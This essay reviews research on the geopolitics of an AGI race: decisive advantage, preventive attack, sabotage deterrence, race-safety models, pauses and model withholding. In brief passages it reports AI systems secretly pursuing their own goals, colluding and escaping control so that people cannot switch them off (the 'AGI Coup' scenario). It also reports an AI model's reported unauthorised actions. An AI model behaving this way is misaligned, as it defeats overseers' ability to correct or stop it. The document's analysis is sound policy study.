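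James Fearon, whose model explains that problem, argues the opposite in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To escape this threat, the state leading in AI would have to destroy all of its rival's weapons in a first strike or build a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks neither is likely, even with superintelligence.

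In a first strike, the attacker would have to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden store of weapons at about the same time. Suppose there are 50 such targets and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is only about 61%, and raising it to 95% would take a success rate of about 99.9% per target. A single missile submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. The attacker also couldn't test the whole operation in advance, so it would have little reason to trust its estimate of the odds.

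This arithmetic assumes that each target survives or fails independently. One breakthrough could make many fail at once, for example by making all submarines visible or by disabling the network that sends launch orders. Fearon answers that the defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use printed tables of random codes and put out large numbers of decoys. If the oceans became transparent, Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could use Lake Superior. A command network outage would also be temporary unless the attacker destroyed the weapons before the defender repaired the network.

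Missile defence has similar problems. A rival could overwhelm it with decoys and manoeuvring missiles, or avoid it by smuggling bombs into the country. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

Fearon also points to North Korea. Its economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous, and the United States has not been able to make it give them up. By the same logic, AI could give one state an economy many times larger than a nuclear-armed rival's without enabling it to conquer that rival.

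He concedes that AI could help a state seize less vital territory, or win conventional battles if it could disable the other side's communications while protecting its own. China might gain an advantage at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also accepts that a state might struggle to adapt its forces quickly enough. He has no answer to AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he considers this fanciful.

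Fearon has the stronger case against a deliberate attack on a well-prepared nuclear power. Countermeasures don't have to work perfectly, because even a small chance of losing several cities should deter most leaders. But building new submarines takes years, so his argument is weaker if the leading state's capabilities improve within months and its rival didn't prepare. His argument also doesn't apply to the great majority of countries, which have no nuclear weapons. A lead in AI could give one state far more control over those countries than any past hegemon had, while a few nuclear states remained outside its control.

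### How slow adoption could blunt a lead

Someone would still have to build and organise the new weapons Aschenbrenner describes. Fearon notes that even a brilliant AI design for a drone swarm would require factories, training and thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests. He expects the greatest military benefits to go to the country that uses AI to improve its defence industry most, which depends on politics and organisation as much as on having the best model. His argument is close to Ding's and Horowitz's explanations of earlier technologies.

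In the same volume, Karl Mueller assumes that countries will need more than a few years to adopt AGI widely in their economies and armed forces. China might therefore be content to let the United States develop AGI first, collect what it could through espionage and then try to put the technology to better use. Experts consulted for *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) also thought China was more likely to lead in using AI than in making breakthroughs.

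If the leader gets AGI eight months early but takes five years to adopt it, a rival that needs only four years will finish first. The rapid growth in Davidson's model requires machines to do physical work on a huge scale, so slow adoption would delay that growth too.

Slow adoption of AI would hold back AI research less than the rest of the economy, because AI companies can use a new model for their own work as soon as they have it. Their lead could therefore widen while the rest of the economy changed little. If AI later sped up adoption too, power could eventually shift more suddenly than the slow start suggested.

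### Outcomes of centralised and dispersed development

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) developed eight scenarios from a literature review and 26 expert interviews. They chose the scenarios for the size of their effects rather than their likelihood.

| Result | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
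|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads: allies share AGI and restrict rivals' access | The New '90s: American companies and the government lead by more than a year |
| Its adversaries gain power | Cold War 2: China reaches rough parity | Authoritarian Advantage: China benefits most from using AGI |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier: AGI spreads to many states and private groups | The AGI Coup: AI systems escape human control |
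| Development stops or slows | The Corked Bottle: an accident leads to a treaty, which both powers secretly evade | Mushroom Cloud Computing: fear of the American lead leads to conflict |

Pavel and colleagues call the degree of centralisation perhaps the most crucial factor. But they designed their table so that every kind of result appears under both centralised and decentralised development, so centralisation alone can't determine who gains. That also depends heavily on their assumptions about cost, control and the balance between attack and defence.

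When development is dispersed, cost largely determines how many actors have power. In Cold War 2, AGI is so expensive that only large states and companies can build it, which leaves the United States and China as rivals of similar strength. In The Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap, or someone steals or publishes the models, and governments lose power to companies, criminals and political radicals. The coalition of democracies stays ahead only because its members agree to restrict chips and because defence keeps pace with attack.

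The New '90s scenario comes closest to American dominance. The United States creates AGI more than a year before anyone else and puts it to use years earlier. This requires that export controls or some other obstacle hold rivals back, that nobody steals the models, that the country depends little on foreign suppliers, and that its AI works as intended. Even then, Pavel and colleagues describe hegemony like that of the United States after the Cold War, rather than complete domination.

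In the Authoritarian Advantage scenario, China gains more from using AGI widely than from inventing it. China replaces low-skilled workers with robots, monitors its population and exports surveillance systems, while unemployment and unrest weaken the United States. The scenario assumes that AGI suits authoritarian government, partly because it could give rulers the honest advice that subordinates are afraid to offer.

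A lead in AI could also end up benefiting no state. In The AGI Coup, a few companies dominate development and neglect safety as they race each other. Governments and armed forces hand more and more decisions to AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals and cooperate with one another. By the time people notice, they depend on the systems too much to switch them off.

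## Would a state that expects to lose the AI race attack first?

Leaders who believe a rival could gain a decisive strategic advantage might start a war to prevent it, even if no such advantage is possible. As in Fearon's example, a promise from the leading state to leave its rivals alone would do little to reassure them. But an attack would look worthwhile to leaders only if they expected a large shift of power, saw it coming in time to act, thought an attack would stop or delay it, and preferred the likely war to falling behind.

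China has the most reason to fear losing the race, but its leaders don't yet seem to expect to lose it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China does not appear determined to race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, finds that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is rising among Beijing's priorities but isn't the central goal that it is in Silicon Valley. Beijing's view could change quickly if American models suddenly improved.

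### What would make an attack more likely

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether developing AGI, which they define as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, could lead to preventive war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in their framework: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict is inevitable.

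A shift in power is most dangerous if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up. These expectations already affect what officials recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the American government after an AGI appeared. Those who thought the first state to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

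An attack puts the follower ahead only if it delays the leader by more than the follower's lag. Suppose the follower is eight months behind and its attack delays the leader by a year. The follower is then four months ahead, as long as the leader doesn't retaliate against the follower's data centres. If the attack delays the leader by only six months, the follower is still two months behind and is now at war. Bombs can destroy computers but not the knowledge of how to train a model, and the leader can keep copies of a finished model elsewhere. Burdette and Demelash therefore advise states to spread out and protect their data centres, so that no single attack could stop development.

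The harm an attacker risks depends mostly on how the victim responds. If both states have nuclear weapons, retaliation could destroy the attacker, which is as bad as anything it fears from its rival's AI. An attack becomes more tempting if leaders think they can keep the war limited.

Leaders will also accept a more damaging war if they expect conflict whatever they do, as Moltke did in 1914. Burdette and Demelash include in this expectation the fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands without fighting. Overall relations between the United States and China therefore matter, since the same AI breakthrough would look less threatening from a country that had shown it could live with its rivals.

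In the later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one, so the leading state may be more likely to attack first than one that expects to lose. This finding is plausible because a state that already has AGI knows how much it is worth and may have better weapons for the attack. A state that is behind has to act earlier, with less evidence and weaker forces.

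American policy discussion gives some support to the idea that a state might attack if it expected to lose the AI race. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report and worked on national security in the Obama administration, thinks China could make a surprise breakthrough. He wants American officials to rehearse deciding when and how they would try to halt a Chinese AGI project. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that the options include bombing Chinese data centres. William Hartung, an American arms analyst quoted by the Chinese-language news site Chinesepress, called it extremely reckless to attack data centres over what China might or might not do with them. The CNAS report is not government policy, but Chinese planners can read it.

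RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race towards artificial general intelligence") notes that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to attack especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking a huge risk over a danger they can't measure. Kreps and colleagues' volume discusses whether the uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself. If it is, slowing AGI development would prolong the danger.

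A state that decides against attacking may still make war more likely by preparing to be attacked. Rendall and colleagues warn that a weaker nuclear power that is falling further behind might let AI make launch decisions so that it could still retaliate after a first strike. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its partly automated "dead hand" system. If the AI misread a crisis or an enemy deceived it, it could start a nuclear war that no leader had chosen.

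### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

The risk of attack is also a reason for the leading state not to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions people use to justify a race to superintelligence, if true, also give rivals good reason to attack before the leader finishes. These assumptions are that the first state to build superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states understand this and care most about survival.

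The leader could avoid this danger if its rivals didn't understand the importance of superintelligence, but that contradicts the second assumption. It could try to keep the project secret, but that is hard with enormous data centres. Its rivals might also choose not to attack because they think they can still win the race, and they might be right about that.

Katzke and Futerman think a state could attack without having to accept all-out nuclear war. It could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even a few small nuclear weapons, and hope that the United States would limit its response for fear of escalation. They also point out that prominent Americans have given China and Russia reason to worry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

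Even if nobody attacked, the winner might lose control of a system that, by assumption, could defeat any army. If it kept control, the few people in charge could become too powerful for a democracy to restrain. For these reasons Katzke and Futerman think winning the race would be worse for a state than an agreement not to race. This makes the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

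Whether a state races can depend on how much it trusts its rival to hold back. Suppose each state values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1−p), so holding back is better only if p is above two thirds. Inspections that raised each side's confidence from 60% to 70% could therefore prevent a race. But if racing alone were worth 7, racing would always be better, and more confidence in the rival's restraint would make racing more tempting.

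The argument is effective against people who want to race because they expect a decisive military advantage, but less so against those who want a lead for ordinary economic or military reasons. Katzke and Futerman also seem too optimistic about inspection. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, but the same companies currently build commercial products and pursue superintelligence, using the same kinds of data centres for both.

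Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a gloomier result with a different model, in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other even though both would gain more from cooperating. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds shared dangers, such as misuse of AI or AI that doesn't do what its developers intended. Whether states see a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma may therefore depend on how seriously they take those dangers.

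### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. His co-authors were Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now head of AI at Meta. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because states would know this, none would try. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the United States and China are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

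The sabotage could escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on its rival's project, then secretly interfere with model training. If that failed, it could move to open cyberattacks and finally to what Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* calls "kinetic strikes on compute and energy infrastructure". Each step would give the rival a chance to stop. The proposal also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

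Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, makes several objections, some of which he first raised with colleagues at RAND. One is that there is no clear point at which to attack, because superintelligence will probably emerge through many small advances, and in some fields long before others. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest watching for AI that improves itself without human researchers. That is a clearer threshold than "superintelligence", but it would still be hard to tell when a company had crossed it, because the share of the work that needs people could fall gradually for years.

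A state would also struggle to know how far a rival had got. Even with Anthropic's help, METR could estimate the company's speed-up only roughly. A foreign intelligence service would have less access and more reason to assume the worst. Supporters of MAIM answer that AI companies are poor at keeping secrets, and that states could agree to inspections. But states that trusted each other enough to allow thorough inspections would have less need to threaten sabotage.

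Mazarr also doubts that either country could carry out the threat. Each has hundreds of AI-related targets, and he thinks neither could hit all of the other's without nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to a bombing campaign but a weaker one to the earlier steps, since a saboteur might only need to disrupt the few largest training runs. Covert sabotage is hard to use as a deterrent for a different reason: a threat deters only if the other side knows about it, but revealing how the sabotage works would help the other side block it.

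Physical attacks could lead to nuclear retaliation, so a state might not believe that its rival would carry one out. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja have defended the proposal. Their case rests on the claim that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them" (quoted in Patell and Guest, *Demonstrating Restraint*, 2026). On this view, a state facing subjugation would accept even a serious risk of nuclear war.

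Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which was fairly stable because neither side could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, each side has to be ready to strike first, and a state that expects sabotage has reason to hurry or hide its work. If it reaches superintelligence in time, it may be able to prevent the attack. MAIM is therefore more convincing as a description of what frightened governments might do than as a plan for keeping them calm. Covert sabotage seems much more likely than bombing, but it would probably slow a project rather than persuade a state to give it up.

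### The Iranian attacks on data centres

In 2026 Iran attacked data centres during a war that had nothing to do with a race for AGI. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran's military and senior leaders in February. According to the newsletter writer Morin (2026), Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates on 2 March. An Iranian news agency said the reason was Amazon's support for American military and intelligence work. All three went offline and were still offline two weeks later. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then published a list of dozens more targets, including sites run by Microsoft and Google.

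The attacks support the claim that data centres are easy to damage. Iran used fairly cheap drones, and an attacker doesn't have to destroy the chips. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* notes that large data centres are costly to conceal, and that disabling the cooling, transformers or generators can shut one down. The United States has agreed to put some of its most advanced data centres in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, within range of the same weapons.

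But the attacks are poor evidence that bombing could stop an AI programme. These were commercial data centres, and American companies trained their best models elsewhere. Texas is also too far from China for the kind of drones that Iran used to reach Bahrain. And Iran was already at war, so it didn't have to decide whether to break the peace, as a preventive attacker would.

### Restraint, reassurance and resilience

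A leading state could reduce the danger by convincing its rivals that it would not use AI to destroy them. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint and think it serves the leader's own interests, since even a war it won could do it severe harm. But a promise about a future in which the leader is much stronger is hard to believe. A penalty that would deter the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made it far richer and more powerful. The United States' intentions could also change, because voters may elect a different president and power can change the people who hold it. Most of the weaknesses below follow from these two problems.

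| Measure | Why it might reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises | Breaking them would damage the leader's reputation | Voters may not care, and a dominant state may no longer need a good reputation |
| Training AI to respect other countries' sovereignty | The AI would refuse to help attack them | The government could retrain it or secretly use another model |
| Chips that prevent AI from having certain capabilities | The leader would lack the means to attack | Rivals would have to inspect the chips, and the leader could later make new ones |
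| Rules on who may use AI and who may authorise war | More people would have to agree to an attack | A later government could replace the people and change the rules |
| Speculative mechanisms, such as AI that automatically degrades | The advantage would not last | The technology may never exist |

Patell and Guest accept that such measures would probably fail to reassure a rival that was certain the United States would soon be able to dominate it and would want to. But real governments are less certain. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50% chance that AI can give a state such power, a 50% chance that the United States will get it if it can be had, and a 40% chance that the United States would then destroy their state. The combined risk is 10%. If they think attacking first carries an 8% risk of an equally bad outcome, they have reason to attack. If American restraint cut the 40%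 chance to 20%, the combined risk would fall to 5%, and waiting would be safer. But if they were certain that the United States would gain this power, the same restraint would only cut the risk from 40% to 20%, and attacking would still look safer.

As an alternative to MAIM, Mazarr wants the United States and China to formally commit not to attack each other's AI development, and to cooperate against dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Because he doesn't expect either side to trust such promises fully, he also wants the United States to improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, keep up in development, and protect its data centres and essential services well enough that an attack would achieve little. The plan relies on his expectation that AI will change the balance of power gradually. He admits that leaders who expected a sudden change might still be tempted to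 attack.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) try to avoid depending on any forecast. They propose that the United States aim to survive the transition whatever course it takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI weapons as they appeared. Unlike a promise, this doesn't require a rival's trust. But defences can look threatening, because a state that no longer fears sabotage is freer to race. Soviet leaders had a similar worry about Reagan's missile defences.

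The proposals conflict mainly over whether AI projects should remain vulnerable to attack. MAIM works only if they do, while Mazarr and the two RAND strategists want to protect them better. Vulnerability might restrain a reckless project, but it also gives an advantage to whoever attacks first. Resilience is the better choice if a sudden shift in power is unlikely, as Mazarr believes. If such a shift is likely, protected data centres could allow one state to build a system that its rivals, and perhaps its own government, could not control.

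States need to prepare for a crisis whatever strategy they choose. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of recommendations for a possible American project, advises detailed planning for a case in which a nuclear-armed adversary thinks the project is about to succeed and so threatens to attack, perhaps with nuclear weapons.

### Taiwan and other smaller wars

A great-power war could also grow out of a dispute that began for other reasons, and Taiwan is the clearest danger. China claims the island, the United States arms it without formally promising to fight for it, and TSMC has its main chip factories there. If Chinese leaders feared that TSMC's chips would soon give the United States a permanent lead in AI, they could blockade the island or destroy the factories, which they might see as less risky than bombing American territory.

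An attack that stopped chip production in Taiwan would not remove the American lead. The United States would keep its existing chips, of which it has far more than China, while Chinese companies would lose the TSMC-made chips that they smuggle or rent abroad. China would gain only if its own factories could keep making enough chips while other countries struggled to replace Taiwan's. Since China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI industry, AI is more likely to affect the timing of an attack than to be its main cause. AI also gives the United States another reason to intervene. New data centres could spread the same problem to other countries, and *Data Center Warfare* (Vogt and Kollars, 2026) predicts that they will change defence planning in the region.

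In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that researchers have neglected wars that don't begin between great powers. They describe three ways such wars could lead to war between great powers. Great powers could back opposite sides and be drawn into the fighting. Many small wars could together damage trust, for instance by filling the news with AI-generated falsehoods. Armies could also test AI weapons in these wars, which would speed up the arms race. Apart from the South China Sea, they are most concerned about India and Pakistan, which now have rival great-power patrons, and Sudan, where six outside states are involved.

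In their model of the direct route, the risk of a great-power war is the rate of smaller wars, multiplied by the share in which great powers take opposite sides, the share of those that start to escalate, and the chance that attempts to calm the crisis fail. They don't put numbers on these factors, but an example with invented numbers shows why the last is so important. In 2024 there were 61 active conflicts involving at least one government, the most since records began in 1946. Suppose that each year great powers take opposite sides in 10% of them, 5% of those start to escalate, and attempts to calm the crisis fail 1% of the time. The risk of a great-power war is then about 0.3% a year, or 6% over twenty years. If those attempts fail 5% of the time, the risk rises to about 1.5% a year, or 26% over twenty years.

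Kempkey and colleagues think AI could make these attempts fail more often. They say no Cold War proxy conflict became a great-power war, but they attribute this to careful crisis management that sometimes barely succeeded. They seem to leave out Korea, where American and Chinese troops fought each other from 1950. Cold War leaders usually had hours to decide, could talk directly, and could deny responsibility for what their allies did. Autonomous weapons could leave leaders less time and make denial harder, and faked videos could make it hard to know what had happened. AI could also help leaders verify reports and manage crises, so the overall effect is uncertain. Kempkey and colleagues are more confident that the risk will rise than about how much. They don't estimate the risk of a war that begins directly between great powers, so they can't show whether that is more or less dangerous than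 escalation from a proxy conflict.

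## Is advanced AI safer in the hands of one state or several?

The number of states with advanced AI affects other dangers besides war. People could lose control of the AI, small groups could use it to kill on a large scale, and whoever leads could dominate everyone else permanently. Spreading AI more widely reduces some of these dangers and increases others.

| Danger | One dominant state | Two rivals | Many holders |
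|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Has time to be careful, but nobody outside can correct its mistakes | A race may cut safety work short | The least careful developer may decide the outcome |
| War | Unlikely once it is dominant, more likely on the way there | Each may fear that the other will pull ahead | More possible disputes, but each rival matters less |
| Misuse by small groups | Easiest to prevent | Both must keep their models secure | Hardest to prevent, though more defenders have AI too |
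| Lasting domination | Most likely | Each can resist the other | Least likely |

The best argument for one dominant state is that, without close rivals, it has time to hold back a dangerous system until its researchers understand it. It can also refuse to publish models that would help terrorists. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that a government with a lead may not use it to improve safety. They note that the Trump administration wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people want. A monopoly could also help a dictator take power inside the leading state, and rivals might attack before the monopoly was complete.

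With two rivals, each can stop the other from dominating the world, and a treaty needs only two parties. But two states far ahead of the rest have the strongest reason to race each other. Levy's work also suggests that the motive for preventive war is stronger in a bipolar system.

Spreading AI among many holders gives the best protection against domination. The main objection is that more holders means more chances for something to go wrong. If each holder had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, independently of the others, the yearly risk would be 2% with one holder and about 33% with twenty. Differences in how careful holders are can raise the risk further. When any one of them can go ahead alone, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to do so, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects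 in 37 countries trying to build AGI, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford to train a frontier model today, but cheaper methods could allow more of them to do so.

### How a race erodes safety

Much of the argument about AI races goes back to a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

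In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. If e is 1, a rival's victory is as bad for the team as a disaster. A large µ means that skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting safety.

Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. With n teams, each then chooses s = µ/(en), or full safety if that figure is above 1. Carelessness hurts a team only if it wins, so a team with many rivals has less to lose by cutting safety. With e = 1 and µ = 2, the model gives these chances of disaster:

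| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's skill | 42% | 67% |

The race in this model is more dangerous when all the teams know each other's skill, because the leader then takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of the second team chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Good intelligence about a rival's progress could therefore be harmful if it shows that the rival is close.

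Adding teams doesn't always increase the risk. If each team knows only its own skill, µ is 5 and e is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. In that case only unskilled teams take risks, and an unskilled team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

The model assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe by working more slowly. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a state without rivals could take its time and still fail. The model also treats success by any team as a good outcome, apart from the rivals' disappointment, so it leaves out war, misuse and domination.

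Rendall and colleagues argue that a state that starts a race risks losing it, provoking a war, or losing control of the AI. They consider loss of control potentially the worst of these because it could mean human extinction. A race leaves less time for safety research and takes money and people away from it. It also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks and for rival countries to work on safety together. They quote Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who warn that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a double-digit chance of losing control, much as some people in the Cold War thought communist rule worse than nuclear war.

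Competition can improve safety, since customers and armies also want AI that follows instructions. But a developer can fix the faults its customers notice and still miss those that appear only when a system is powerful enough to resist correction, and a race gives it little reason to look for them.

In Root's RAND models, the United States and China sabotage each other unless shared dangers give them a reason to cooperate. A government that doesn't believe in those dangers would have little reason to stop the sabotage. Sudden "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike each make the competition worse. The effect of repeated rounds is surprising, because in many games repetition helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating later.

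### How long a leader can afford to wait

A leader can slow down to work on safety, but only until the follower catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long that takes with a model in which the follower does its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month by imitating the leader.

If the leader halts, a follower that closes 5% of the remaining gap each month by imitation alone needs about 14 months to halve it. Gan uses a higher rate, 10.6%, which cuts this to about six and a half months. Imitation slows as the gap shrinks, because there is less left to copy, so the follower also needs its own research to close the gap completely.

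In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind, and 81% of its progress comes from imitation. Once the leader stops, the follower would take about 16 months to catch up if its own research stayed at the initial pace. It takes 12 months because that research speeds up as its computers and AI improve. The leader can therefore stop for about twice the length of its lead before the follower catches up. Gan chose the imitation rate of 10.6%, rather than measuring it, to match judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, about how far behind a follower would be and how long it would need to catch up.

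The leader can gain time by making imitation harder or by slowing the follower's own research. In the example, halving the rate of imitation extends the 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter extends them to 13.5. Small cuts of equal size have about the same effect, and a 10% cut in either adds roughly 0.6 months. By this estimate, protecting models from theft and distillation is as worthwhile as restricting chips, if it costs no more.

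In Gan's example, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race at full speed and 29% if the leader halts for 12 months while safety research continues. The 80% follows from pessimistic inputs, and the drop to 29% assumes that the first country to reach the most advanced level of AI ends the danger from both countries' systems. If both countries pause for 24 months, the chance is 7% under that assumption, but 79% if the follower's development stays dangerous after the leader finishes.

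A leader that slows down at the wrong time can increase the total risk. Gan tests a policy under which the leader advances only as fast as a fixed limit on monthly risk allows. The policy lowers the risk posed by the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, but when a rival is racing, it raises the total risk from 80% to 97%. The limit slows the leader most when AI is already very capable, which gives the rival time to build equally dangerous systems with less safety research behind them.

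Anthropic recently tried a much shorter delay in practice. In an essay on 30 November 2026, its CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks. He had called for slower AI development in September, as Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In the essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that the company wanted to improve alignment and protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the delay. An earlier pause of several weeks did follow incidents, including unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

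Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. But the delay applied only to Anthropic. A company that pauses alone gives up part of its lead over its American competitors and probably does little to slow the country as a whole.

Pauses also do less if researchers can keep using the AI they already have. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model for their own research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During either wait, research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

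In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. No American lead is that long, so the project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China. Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. The two sides disagree mainly about how hard the safety problem is. If one more year would be enough to solve it, the leading state might manage the slowdown alone, but if it takes ten, that state needs its rival's agreement.

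### Who withholding a model delays

A leading state could also keep its best models from the public in the hope of slowing attackers and giving defenders time to prepare. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar one. A foreign intelligence service may be able to steal the model, distil it or use one from another country. Volunteers who maintain widely used software often have none of these options, though they may need the model to find security flaws in their code.

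Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance per unit of time of finding a substitute for a withheld AI model. In the main example, capable attackers take just over a year on average to find one, and defenders take about 17 months. A year after the developer decides to withhold the model, the attackers have a 61% chance of having found a substitute and the defenders a 50% chance. Publishing the model would have raised the attackers' chance by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50.

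This result depends on attackers finding substitutes faster than defenders. If attackers need five years on average and defenders eight months, publication gives attackers 3.7 times as much extra access as defenders after a year. The model could also be much more useful for attack than for defence, which would favour withholding it even if attackers found substitutes faster. Less skilled attackers have few other ways to get such a model, so they gain almost the full benefit when a developer publishes it. Built-in safeguards may deter some of these attackers, although experts can remove the safeguards. Once the model is published, nobody can recall the copies.

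A compromise is to give the model to selected defenders first and publish it later, as Anthropic partly did when it offered Mythos to a few trusted organisations. In Commey's main example, the best policy is to give defenders a head start of about 21 months, though this is only slightly better than publishing the model immediately with safeguards. Both are better than withholding it permanently. The head start helps only if defenders finish fixing their systems before attackers find a substitute. The chance of that is about 72% in the main example, but 11% if defenders need two years on average, attackers need three months and the head start lasts one year.

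Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and permanent withholding was best in 18% of them. That share was 8% with a narrower range of assumptions and 32% with a wider one, so it is weak evidence of how often withholding is right in practice. The argument for publication is strongest in cyber security, where a defender can use the same model to find a flaw and repair it. It is weaker for biological weapons, because AI that helps someone design a pathogen doesn't provide hospitals with a vaccine against it.

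The argument also depends on how large the lead is. If China already has a similar model, withholding an American one does not deny the Chinese government that capability and may leave American defenders worse off. But if a model is far ahead of all others, attackers can only get a comparable one by stealing or distilling it. A state could therefore reasonably publish older models and keep its newest ones private.

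### Agreeing limits and sharing control

Two rivals could pause AI development together, so that neither gains on the other. The AI Futures Project's Plan A is the most detailed version of this idea. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres.

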